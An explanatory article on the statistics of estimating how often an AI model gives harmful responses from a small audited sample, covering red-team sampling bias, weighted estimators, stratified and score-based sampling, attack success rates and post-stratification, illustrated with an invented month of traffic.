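# Estimating the overall rate of harmful AI behaviour from a small audited sample

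## The rate to be estimated and the sample it is estimated from

Estimating how often an AI model causes harm is a problem of statistical inference. Evaluators carefully grade a few hundred or a few thousand of the model's responses to estimate the rate of harmful responses across all of its use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. Official statisticians faced a similar gap between sample and population long before. In 1895 Anders Kiaer, the founder of Statistics Norway, told a sceptical profession that a well-chosen part of a population could provide useful information about the whole. *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling* (Brewer, 2014) treats this as the start of modern survey sampling.

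Many of the graded responses come from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail. Suppose a red team audits 1,000 responses, carefully grading each as harmful or not, and reports 57 failures. That 5.7% failure rate doesn't show how often the model responds harmfully in use, because the team picked responses that looked likely to go wrong. Developers give the same warning about their own tests. OpenAI's system card for *GPT-5.5 Instant*, one of its 2026 models, reports results on prompts built around cases that earlier models handled badly, and adds, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

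### An invented month of traffic

The example below is invented, and later sections reuse its numbers. A model serves 1,000,000 turns in one month, where a turn is a user's message and the model's response. A red team audits 1,000 of them.

| Kind of turn | Turns in the month | Share of traffic | Audits | Failures | Failure rate among audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 900,000 | 90% | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
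| Health and emotional advice | 90,000 | 9% | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Security and chemistry | 10,000 | 1% | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| All turns | 1,000,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 57 | 5.7% |

The team audited most heavily where it expected failures. It audited one in 20 of the security and chemistry turns but only one in 4,500 of the ordinary ones, so half of its audits come from a hundredth of the traffic. Of the 57 failures, 50 came from that hundredth. If the audited turns in each group were typical of their group, weighting the groups by traffic would lower the estimated overall rate to about 0.7%.

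### Population, unit and estimand

The population is the set of all responses that a claim covers, here the month's million turns. Each member is a unit. The estimand is the exact quantity the evaluator wants to know about the population, such as the share of turns that are harmful.

The estimated rate depends partly on which population is sampled. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study of OpenAI's models, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) drew user turns uniformly at random from ChatGPT traffic. They used only conversations from users who allow their data to be used for model improvement, and excluded temporary chats, enterprise and API traffic, and any conversation with a file attached. A uniform sample supports claims only about the population it was drawn from, and they acknowledge that their rates best represent this filtered traffic.

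The unit being counted matters as much. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Both figures can be right because one counts users and the other counts messages. These figures describe what users write, but the choice of unit affects failure rates in the same way. If a model gives one harmful response in a conversation of 50 turns, its failure rate for that conversation is 2% when counted by turn and 100% when counted by conversation.

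Some populations also need weights. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, that measures what share of each day's views went to content breaking a given policy. If item $j$ received $C_j$ views and $Y_j$ is 1 when it breaks the policy and 0 otherwise, the estimand is

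$$\theta = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j}.$$

This figure weights each violating post by its views, so a post that nobody opens adds nothing. A chatbot's response usually has a single reader, so the weights are equal and the figure is a plain proportion. Dobi and colleagues also tie $Y_j$ to the policy in effect on the day, so changing the definition of harm changes the estimand even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

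### Samples, bias and variance

In a probability sample, every unit of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection, though the chances may differ between units. A red-team sample consists of turns that testers chose or wrote because they seemed likely to make the model fail. Nobody knows what chance any given turn had of being selected, and the turns that testers wrote may not belong to the population.

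The quality of an estimate depends on its bias and its variance. Bias is the difference between the average estimate, over many repetitions of the same sampling procedure, and the true value. Variance measures how far the estimates scatter around their own average. The mean squared error combines them:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Auditing more runs reduces the variance of the estimate but not its bias. The red team's 57 in 1,000 gives a textbook 95% interval of about 4.3% to 7.1%. With ten times as many audits, chosen in the same way and failing at the same rate, the interval would shrink to between 5.2% and 6.2%. If the true rate in use is near 0.7%, the larger audit would only increase confidence in an estimate that is about five percentage points too high. A simple random sample of 1,000 turns would contain about seven harmful ones, give or take two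 or three, which would give an imprecise but unbiased estimate.

Matching a hand-picked sample to the population on a few known characteristics does not make it a probability sample. Brewer recounts how, in the 1920s, the Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani selected 29 of Italy's 214 census districts so that the sample reproduced the national averages of seven important variables almost exactly. The statistician Jerzy Neyman later showed that the 29 districts differed substantially from the country as a whole on other important variables. A set of red-team prompts that matches real traffic by topic and language can fail in the same way if the testers picked the nastier requests within each topic.

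### Two ways of getting from sample to population

Neyman's criticism appeared in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934), the paper that laid the foundations of probability sampling. Statisticians call the approach design-based inference. It treats the population as a fixed list in which each of the million turns either is harmful or is not, and grading would reveal which. All the randomness comes from which turns are drawn. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) lays out the usual steps, which are to describe the population, describe how the design selects units from it, and derive how an estimate behaves over all the samples the design could have produced.

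For simple random sampling the derivation is short. Let $y_i$ be 1 if turn $i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise, and let $S_i$ be 1 if turn $i$ enters the sample. When $n$ turns out of $N$ enter at random, each $S_i$ has expected value $n/N$, and so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\, y_i\right] = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{n}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i .$$

The average sample rate equals the population rate, and the proof doesn't depend on how harm is distributed among topics, users or days. Neyman's result was attractive for the same reason. He showed that, for large enough samples, confidence intervals keep their stated error rate "whatever the unknown properties of the population", a phrase *Sample survey theory and methods*, a historical review, quotes. The condition on sample size matters when harmful turns are rare, since 1,000 audits can be a small sample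 if only seven of them are failures.

In model-based inference, as *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data with potential applications to health disparities* (2023) describes it, the population is itself one realisation of a random process, which the statistician represents with a model that has unknown parameters. The statistician estimates the parameters from the sample, then uses the fitted model to predict the results for the units that nobody graded. An evaluator might assume that every security and chemistry turn has the same probability of failure, estimate it at 10% from the red team's 50 failures in 500, and apply it to the other 9,500 turns of that kind. The evaluator no longer needs to know each turn's chance of selection, but must assume that, among turns of this kind, the team's reasons for choosing a turn had nothing to do with how the AI responded to it, which is a strong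 assumption for a red team.

Design-based inference assumes little about the population but has difficulty with small groups. Model-based estimates are biased when the model is wrong, as *Bayesian Nonparametric Weighted Sampling Inference* (2013) warns. Statisticians have disputed the merits of the two approaches since the 1970s. Purely design-based inference is impossible for a red-team sample, however, because no record gives the selection probabilities. Outside information about the population has to make up for them. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018) takes this information from a separate probability sample. In the running example, the traffic shares of the three kinds of turn provide part of it.

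The choice also affects whether the claim is about a fixed list or the process that produced it. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Both can be estimated from the same test results, but the estimate for the wider universe needs a wider interval because it must also account for chance in which questions the benchmark's makers included. Similarly, an audit of last month's turns gives a wider interval for next month's rate than for last month's.

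### Four quantities that people call "the amount of harm"

"How much harm does the model do?" can mean at least four things, and each has its own formula.

The rate per turn is the share of turns that are harmful:

$$\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i .$$

It suits comparisons between models or months, because it does not depend on the volume of traffic.

The expected number of harmful events does depend on volume. For turns that lie in the future, let $p_i$ be the probability that turn $i$ produces a harmful response. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability when the query is fixed and only the model's output varies, and they find that many queries which the model nearly always refuses still have a small, nonzero one. Over $N$ turns the expected number is

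$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i = N\bar{p},$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average probability. At 5.7% the invented month would hold 57,000 harmful turns, and at 0.7% about 7,000. If traffic doubles and the model stays the same, so does the rate, but twice as many people come to harm.

Neither quantity distinguishes a rude reply from working instructions for a weapon. A severity-weighted total does. With $K$ kinds of harmful behaviour, a weight $w_k$ for each, and $\theta_k$ for the rate of behaviour $k$,

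$$H = N\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\theta_k .$$

A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 turns and has a weight of 100 counts as much as one that occurs once in 1,000 turns and has a weight of 1. Published work often assigns the weights to single responses. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific misuse, scores a response by multiplying the hazard level of the request, from 1 to 5, by a factor between 0.25 and 1 that reflects how executable the response is and how much new risk it adds. A refusal scores zero. The worst response scores 5 and the mildest non-refusal scores 0.25, so twenty of the mildest count as much as one of the worst. This 20-to-1 ratio comes from the designers' choice of scale, not from measurement, and a different scale could reverse the ranking of two models.

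Evaluators have to decide which responses count as zero harm. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, defines expected harm as an average over all queries, with a query counted as zero if the model did not comply. Some models return an empty response with no explanation. The main convention counts an empty response as safe because the user receives nothing, while an alternative assigns it the average severity of the responses that did comply.

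The severity of failures can change independently of their frequency. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) graded unsafe responses on a four-level severity scale and found that a new training method made failures less frequent and shifted the remaining ones from the moderate and high levels towards the low and negligible. The rate per turn would show only the drop in frequency.

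For the gravest behaviours a single event may be the whole concern. The chance of at least one in $N$ turns is

$$A = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i) \approx 1 - e^{-\lambda},$$

where the approximation holds when every $p_i$ is small. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million per turn has an expected count of one over the invented month, and a 63% chance of occurring at least once. A random sample of 1,000 turns would have about one chance in a thousand of containing it. For the everyday failures in the example, with thousands of expected events, $A$ is so close to 1 that it carries no information.

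The product formula also assumes that failures are independent, an assumption that isn't needed to calculate the expected number of failures. When one successful trick spreads among many users, failures cluster, and the chance of a month with none may rise even though the expected number stays the same.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Red teams usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, the fraction of attacks judged successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such a rate is an estimate like any other, and that it is often unclear what it is an estimate of. They define the estimand through a threat model with three components: criteria $s$ that determine which responses count as a success for the attacker, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of the harmful goals that attackers pursue, and the conditions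 of the attack, such as the information and resources available. For a target system $L$ and a prompt $P$ that expresses the goal, the simplest version is

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,s(L(P);P)=1\,\right].$$

In practice, a finite list of prompts stands in for $\mathcal{D}$, and a judge, often another model, stands in for $s$. The red team's 5.7% estimates the failure probability under a distribution of goals in which half of all requests concern security and chemistry, which is not true of any user population. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that rates for different kinds of harm become comparable if the prompts follow the distribution of harmful requests in real use. Otherwise, the rates may differ only because the testers wrote harder prompts for one topic than for another.

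Both the prompts and the judge can be poor stand-ins. The paper examines ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test for forbidden political activity. For one prompt, complying would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy; seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence about safety. The paper also constructs an example in which two systems each truly fail half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on both. The expected success rates based on the judge's verdicts are 46% and 60%, because its errors lean in different directions for the two systems.

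The number of attempts is easier to overlook. One study that Chouldechova and colleagues reanalyse reported a success rate of 89% for its own method of attacking Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, against 31% for a rival. The rival had one response per prompt in which to succeed. The new method had 392, from eight samples under each of 49 settings of the model's text generator, and succeeded if the most promising of them was harmful. If a single response to some prompt has probability $p$ of being harmful, the chance that at least one of $K$ responses is harmful equals

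$$1-(1-p)^K .$$

With $p=0.01$ and $K=392$, this comes to 98%. The paper likens the comparison to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. Its own experiment sampled 50 responses to each of 160 plain harmful prompts, with no attack method, at a very random setting. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response succeeded. The best of 17 purpose-built attacks in an earlier study had reached 88%, though with a different judge.

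An evaluator also cannot convert a best-of-$K$ figure back into a rate per response from the average alone. In the running example, 10% of the audited security and chemistry turns failed. If every such request had the same 10% chance of failure, a team that tried each one ten times and counted any failure would report 65%. If instead a tenth of the requests always failed and the rest never did, the same team would report 10%, however often it tried. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial evaluation, therefore recommends that evaluators estimate the distribution of attack success probabilities across prompts, which determines the result for any number of attempts.

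A best-of-ten rate is a sensible estimand when the concern is an attacker who will try ten times. To estimate the rate per turn, an evaluator needs the outcome of every attempt, including failures, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often don't make clear even how they calculated their success rates.

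## Drawing the audit as a random sample

An evaluator with access to a model's logs can use a random-number generator to choose which turns to audit, instead of starting from turns that a red team chose. The evaluator then knows every turn's chance of selection. If none of these chances is zero, weighting the audits corrects for any differences between the chances.

### Weighting each audit by its chance of selection

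Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that turn $i$ enters the sample. In 1952 Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the estimator that now carries their names. It divides each audited outcome by its chance of selection, adds up the results and divides by the size of the population:

$$\hat\theta_{HT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{S_i\,y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

As before, $S_i$ is 1 if turn $i$ enters the sample and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is $\pi_i$, so the chances cancel turn by turn and the estimator is unbiased:

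$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_{HT}] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi_i\,y_i}{\pi_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i = \theta .$$

The argument fails if any turn has no chance of selection, because that turn's $S_i$ is always zero and any harm in it drops out of the sum.

In the running example, suppose an evaluator keeps the red team's split of 200, 300 and 500 audits but draws the turns at random within each kind. Each ordinary audit then has a weight of 4,500, each audit of health and emotional advice 300, and each audit of security and chemistry 20. If the evaluator finds the same 1, 6 and 50 failures, the estimated number of harmful turns in the month is 4,500 + 1,800 + 1,000 = 7,300, a rate of 0.73%. More than half of that total comes from one ordinary audit. The estimate would be 0.28% with no ordinary failures in the sample and 1.18% with two.

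The Hájek estimator, named after the Czech statistician Jaroslav Hájek, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$:

$$\hat\theta_{H} = \frac{\sum_{i} S_i\,y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i} S_i/\pi_i}.$$

The Hájek estimate works when $N$ is unknown and, unlike the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, can never exceed 100%. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) describes it as accepting a little bias for much lower variance when the chances of selection are very unequal. This trade-off is less attractive when harm is rare and $N$ is known. A harmless turn adds nothing to the Horvitz–Thompson sum, however large its weight, but it does add to the Hájek denominator, so a few heavily weighted harmless turns can move the Hájek estimate.

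Auditing only the turns with the highest risk scores does not produce a probability sample, because turns below the cut-off have no chance of selection. Zhang, Yang and Pellegrino (2026), in *You Get What You Sample*, measured the error this kind of selection causes in web security, where researchers usually test only the most popular sites. They checked 500,000 ranked domains for security problems, then compared estimates from different samples with the result for the full list. Taking the top of the ranking gave a typical error of 2.6 percentage points, while random, systematic (every $k$th domain) and stratified samples gave errors below 0.3 points. Combining the top 5,000 or 10,000 domains with a random sample of the rest would still have given a biased estimate, because of the bias from the top domains.

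An evaluator can audit all of the riskiest turns and a random sample of the rest without biasing the estimated rate, provided each of the riskiest turns counts once and each randomly drawn turn counts for all the turns it represents.

### Dividing the audits among strata

In stratified sampling the evaluator splits the population into strata, such as the three kinds of turn, and fixes the number of audits $n_h$ to draw at random from each. With $W_h$ for the stratum's share of the population and $\hat p_h$ for the failure rate among its audits, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator becomes

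$$\hat\theta = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h .$$

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, give a short proof that this is unbiased for any strata and any division of the audits, so long as each stratum gets at least one. A poor choice of strata therefore costs precision and nothing else. When the audits are a small fraction of each stratum, the variance is

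$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \sum_h \frac{W_h^2\,\sigma_h^2}{n_h}, \qquad \sigma_h^2 = p_h(1-p_h),$$

where $p_h$ is the stratum's true failure rate. Neyman's 1934 paper also gave the division that makes this as small as possible. As *TS-Neyman* (2026) puts it, the number of audits in a stratum should be proportional to its size times its standard deviation, $N_h\sigma_h$.

Suppose the true failure rates in the example are 0.5%, 2% and 10%, so 0.73% of all turns are harmful. The table compares four ways of allocating 1,000 audits. The standard error, the square root of the variance, measures how far an estimate typically is from the true rate.

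| Design | Ordinary tasks | Health and emotional advice | Security and chemistry | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | about 900 | about 90 | about 10 | 0.27 |
| Stratified, in proportion to traffic | 900 | 90 | 10 | 0.27 |
| Stratified, Neyman allocation | 803 | 159 | 38 | 0.25 |
| Stratified, the red team's allocation | 200 | 300 | 500 | 0.45 |

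The red team's allocation does worst even though the evaluator now draws at random and weights correctly. Ordinary turns make up 4,500 of the month's 7,300 harmful turns but get only 200 audits, so about 97% of the variance comes from that stratum. The 500 audits of security and chemistry turns give a precise rate for a group that adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the overall rate. A simple random sample of about 350 turns would have estimated the overall rate as precisely.

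The red team made a security turn 225 times as likely to be audited as an ordinary one. Neyman allocation would make it only about four times as likely. Security turns fail 20 times as often as ordinary ones, but for rare failures the standard deviation grows with the square root of the failure rate.

Heavily oversampling a risky topic makes the estimate more precise when that topic holds most of the failures. Suppose instead that one in 20,000 ordinary turns and one in 2,000 advice turns fail, while security and chemistry turns still fail 10% of the time. Then security and chemistry account for 1,000 of the month's 1,090 harmful turns. The red team's allocation gives a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.10 for simple random sampling. Neyman allocation, which assigns 264 audits to security and chemistry, gives 0.04.

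The best way to divide the audits also depends on the quantity being estimated. For the failure rate in security and chemistry alone, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points with 500 audits and 9.5 with 10. For a severity-weighted total in which one security failure counts as much as 100 other failures, the best division assigns about 800 of the original 1,000 audits to security.

### Estimating the variation before the audit

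Neyman allocation requires each stratum's standard deviation, which depends on the failure rate that the audit is meant to find. One remedy is a pilot audit. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) first audits 10 outputs from each stratum, then divides the remaining budget according to the estimated variation. It adds half a success and half a failure to each stratum's pilot counts, because a stratum with no observed failures would otherwise appear to have no variation and receive almost no further audits.

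Ten pilot audits per stratum are too few when failures are rare. In the example, a pilot of 10 ordinary turns has a 95% chance of containing no failure, and the adjusted estimate of their failure rate is then 4.5%, nine times the true rate. There is a 27% chance that all 30 pilot audits find no failure. The three strata then look equally variable, and the rest of the budget is divided roughly in proportion to traffic. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Cai and Rafi that noise from a small pilot can make the estimated Neyman allocation less efficient than a balanced one.

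Automatic scores offer a way to guess the variation without a pilot. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this on 19 question-answering systems in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. People had already judged whether the cited evidence supported each system's 1,000 answers, so the true rate was known. The researchers sorted the answers into ten strata by an automatic score and drew 250 of the human labels. Simply drawing in proportion to stratum size helped a great deal. For one system, the mean squared error was almost three times as large without the strata.

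Next they used the scores to predict the variation within each stratum and allocated the labels among the strata with Neyman's formula. This lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the changes ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the top stratum had scores close to 1, which implied that nearly all its answers were supported and varied little, so the formula cut its labels from 25 to 5. Only 77% of the stratum's answers were actually supported. The authors recommend starting with proportional sampling within score strata, which is sensible for safety audits because a classifier's confident "safe" verdicts most need checking.

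The *Active Testing* paper uses scores more cautiously to estimate a language model's accuracy on benchmarks. A smaller model answers each question ten times, and the method uses the consistency of those answers to predict the standard deviation in each stratum. On one benchmark of academic questions, proportional allocation reduced the mean squared error to 91.4% of that under simple random sampling. Approximate Neyman allocation reduced it to 83.7%, close to the 82.8% possible with the true standard deviations. The method adds 0.75 to each predicted standard deviation, which can never exceed 0.5, so before rounding no stratum's sampling rate can be more than 1.67 times another's. This limits both the gain from good scores and the harm from bad ones.

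### Sampling in proportion to a risk score

Strata treat all their members alike. With a risk score for every turn, an evaluator can give each turn its own chance of selection, and has to decide how closely the chance should follow the risk. Let $r_i$ be the true probability that turn $i$ is harmful. When turns enter the sample independently with small chances, the variance of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is about

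$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{r_i}{\pi_i}.$$

For a fixed expected number of audits, this is smallest when $\pi_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{r_i}$, which is Neyman's rule again. Making $\pi_i$ proportional to the risk $r_i$ itself finds more failures than giving every turn an equal chance, but it gives exactly the same value. In the example, that would mean 616, 247 and 137 audits, with a standard error of 0.27 percentage points, the same as simple random sampling.

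Classifier scores are rarely true probabilities, so practitioners tune how strongly the sampling follows them. Pinterest's system, which measures the share of views that went to violating content, is a worked case. Dobi and colleagues give item $j$, with $C_j$ views and risk score $s_j$, the sampling weight

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon).$$

The exponent $\nu$ controls how much popular items gain and $\gamma$ how much risky ones do. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps every chance above zero, and new items without a score receive the day's median. Each draw selects item $j$ with probability $p_j = w_j/\sum_k w_k$. A language model, monitored against human reviewers, then labels the sampled items. The estimate has the same form as Hájek's:

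$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_{j} C_jY_j/p_j}{\sum_{j} C_j/p_j},$$

where both sums run over the draws. The risk score affects only which items the system samples and never serves as a label. In production $\nu$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, so the views cancel and each sampled item counts in proportion to $1/(s_j+\epsilon)$.

The gain in precision was measured in a simulation that made 10,000 draws from 300,000 items, about 0.5% of which broke the policy. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%, which would take about 3.4 times as many labels without the score. Raising $\gamma$ to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%, but at $\gamma = 4$ it was 2.9 times as wide as at $\gamma = 1$. At $\gamma = 4$, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated the estimates.

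The simulated scores separated violations from everything else well, averaging 0.8 for violations and 0.2 for the rest. When the researchers made the scores less informative, the interval widened by 27% and then 63%, while the bias stayed within 0.3% of the true rate. A stale classifier therefore makes the estimate less precise, with little effect on its bias.

Evidence from production is less direct. In three policy areas, adding the score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8. Pinterest keeps the underlying rates confidential and doesn't report how much narrower its production intervals became. The simulation at $\gamma = 4$ suggests that precision can't be inferred from the number of violations found.

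### Tests of score-based designs

Stratified importance sampling combines strata with risk scores. The evaluator divides the audits among strata in proportion to size and then, within each stratum, favours the higher-scoring units. If $q_h(i)$ is the chance that a draw in stratum $h$ picks unit $i$, the estimator is

$$\hat\theta = \sum_h W_h\,\frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{i} \frac{y_i}{N_h\,q_h(i)},$$

with the inner sum over the $n_h$ draws. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, prove that it beats ordinary stratified sampling exactly when the weighting lowers the variance within strata on average, counting each stratum by its size. Scores can mislead in some strata if they help enough in others.

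They tested the method on classifiers for six datasets, repeating each design 250 to 1,000 times. The table gives results for five of them, at the smaller sample size where the main comparison used two. An efficiency of 2 means half the mean squared error of simple random sampling.

| Dataset | Error rate of the classifier | Labels | Stratified | Importance sampling | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
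| Industrial deployment | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 18.83% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The gains are largest where errors are rarest, which is encouraging for estimating harm rates below 1%, but they are not guaranteed. On the sixth dataset, another set of handwritten digits, importance sampling alone reached 3.44 with 80 labels, while the combination reached only 2.20. These results also come from representative settings in a larger grid of strata and scores, whereas an evaluator must choose one setting before seeing any labels.

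Asgari and colleagues found less favourable results for score-based designs in general. Their replication study tested whether methods developed for image classifiers also work for language models that classify code. They used 17 fine-tuned models and three tasks: detecting duplicated code, security vulnerabilities and "technical debt", meaning known shortcuts that programmers will have to fix later. They compared simple random sampling with twelve selection strategies, each guided by seven different scores. They ran every combination 30 times, selecting 200 tests each time.

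When estimating accuracy, simple random sampling had a typical error of 2.5 percentage points on the duplicates task and 3.4 on the other two. Only about a quarter of the 252 combinations of strategy, score and task did better, and most of those used one of two strategies that spread their strata across the whole range of the score. The strategies that found the most failures gave some of the worst estimates. With one score on the duplicates task, RHC sampling found about 92 failures where simple random sampling found 41, but its error was 11.1 points against 2.5.

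Asgari and colleagues also applied both estimators to the same sampling design. Each had the lower error in 10 of 21 comparisons, with one tie. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator was riskier because its worst typical error was 34.9 percentage points, compared with 10.4 for the Hájek estimator.

All but one of these models failed roughly a quarter to three-fifths of the tests. A plain random sample already contains plenty of failures at those rates, so the study is weaker evidence about rare harm than about the danger of trusting a score too much.

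### When the score misses failures

That danger is greatest when a score gives some failures almost no chance of selection. In the running example, suppose a classifier flags 50,000 of the million turns as risky. The flagged turns include 5,300 of the 7,300 harmful ones, and the other 2,000 are among the 950,000 unflagged turns. Under Neyman allocation, the evaluator audits 261 flagged turns and 739 unflagged ones, which lowers the standard error from 0.27 to 0.19 percentage points.

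If the evaluator trusts the classifier more and spends 980 audits on flagged turns and 20 on the rest, each unflagged audit stands for 47,500 turns. About 96% of the time, none of the 20 is a failure. The estimate is then near 0.53%, with an apparent 95% interval of about 0.43% to 0.63%, which excludes the true rate of 0.73%. In most of the remaining cases, there is one failure among the 20 and the estimate jumps to about 5.3%. The estimator is still unbiased, because the rare overestimates balance the common underestimates, but almost every sample would give a misleading result. The true standard error is 0.98 percentage points, about 20 times the standard error calculated from a typical sample.

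The *Active Testing* paper reports the same problem with real models. An existing estimator, which weights each question by the inverse of its selection chance, failed to beat simple random sampling on any of four benchmarks. The selection chances were based on a smaller model's uncertainty, but the larger model was sometimes unsure where the smaller one was confident. The large weights on those questions dominated the result.

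If some turns have zero chance of being selected, auditing more of the others does not remove the bias. If an evaluator never looks at unflagged turns, their estimate will converge to 0.53% however many flagged ones they audit. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) states the condition for avoiding this bias: every input that could fail must have a positive probability of selection. A tiny floor such as Pinterest's $\epsilon$ meets this condition but does not keep the weights small.

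The same paper recommends defensive sampling, which draws a fixed share of the sample from the original population without using the score. If the evaluator in the example draws half of the 1,000 audits from the whole log, about 485 fall on unflagged turns. Each audit then represents at most about 2,000 turns, and the standard error drops from 0.98 to 0.21 percentage points.

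## Reweighting a red-team sample to match real use

Drawing a random sample requires access to the logs and a budget for new audits. Often an evaluator has only a red team's finished results and some figures on how people use the model. The evaluator can combine the two with post-stratification, which *Survey Statistics*, a 2025 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, likens to "damage control after we forgot to stratify". This means sorting the existing audits into cells, then weighting each cell by its share of real use.

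### Post-stratification step by step

The evaluator first chooses the cells, which must be defined by something known for both the audited sample and the population, such as topic or language. Cells help most when they predict failure or which turns the red team picked. The three kinds of turn in the running example predict both.

The second step is to find each cell's share of the population, $W_h$, and the third is to compute the failure rate among its audits, $\hat p_h$. The last is to add up the rates, each multiplied by its cell's share:

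$$\hat\theta_{PS}=\sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h = 0.45\% + 0.18\% + 0.10\% = 0.73\%.$$

The same calculation can be done by weighting each audit. Little (1993), in *Post-Stratification*, gives each case in cell $h$ the weight $nW_h/n_h$, where $n$ is the size of the whole sample and $n_h$ is the number of cases in the cell. An ordinary audit then counts as 4.5 audits, an advice audit as 0.3 and a security audit as 0.02. With these weights, the red team's 57 failures count as 7.3 in 1,000.

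The raw rate exceeds the reweighted one by

$$\sum_h \left(\frac{n_h}{n}-W_h\right)\hat p_h ,$$

so a cell matters to the correction only if the red team over- or under-sampled it and its failure rate is high enough to count. Security and chemistry turns alone account for 4.9 of the 4.97 percentage points between 5.7% and 0.73%.

Reweighting changes the overall estimate little when the groups have similar averages. In *Post-Stratification Challenges*, Junker (2012) gives an invented example in which 20 students are asked how many hours a week they study. Male engineers make up 40% of the sample but 31% of the university, while male liberal arts students make up 10% of the sample but 19% of the university. Weighting corrects both imbalances, but the average only falls from 30.05 hours to 29.91 because the four groups study for roughly the same time.

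As in the stratified random sample with the same split of audits, the standard error is 0.45 percentage points, and more than half of the estimate comes from one failure on an ordinary task. The exact 95% interval for one failure in 200 audits is 0.01% to 2.75%, so ordinary tasks might contribute between almost nothing and 2.5 percentage points to the overall rate. The red team's other 800 audits can't narrow that range.

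### What the calculation assumes

The arithmetic is the same as for a stratified random sample. A random draw would guarantee that, on average, the audited turns in a cell fail as often as the unaudited ones, but here the evaluator has to assume this. Junker's equivalent condition for surveys is that a person's decision to respond must not depend on the answer they would have given. Statisticians call selection that meets this condition ignorable.

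Reweighting by topic assumes that red-team turns and real turns in the same topic cell fail equally often. This is doubtful because of how a red team chooses its turns and because topic cells are coarse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compares harmful queries with 25 machine-written rewordings and finds that a rewording can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Two requests for the same information can therefore fall in the same cell but have very different failure rates. If the testers favoured riskier wordings, the reweighted estimate of 0.73% is too high.

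Even so, partial correction is usually better than none. *Survey Statistics* cites a 1979 simulation study in which Holt and Smith compared post-stratified estimates with plain sample averages. Post-stratification usually did much better, though not in every case.

### Empty cells, tiny cells and large weights

Finer cells make the assumption easier to believe, but they leave fewer audits in each cell. Crossing the three kinds of turn with 20 languages would make 60 cells, and the 200 ordinary audits would average ten per language. A red team that works mostly in English would leave many of these cells empty.

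If a cell contains no audits, its failure rate can't be estimated, so the post-stratified estimate is undefined. *weightflow* (2026), a survey-weighting package, raises a warning when a population cell contains no sampled unit. An evaluator who drops the cell and rescales the others assumes the dropped cell fails at the average rate of the rest. A cell with a single audit is easier to overlook because the formula still returns a number. If that cell holds 2% of traffic, its one audit adds either zero or two percentage points to the estimate.

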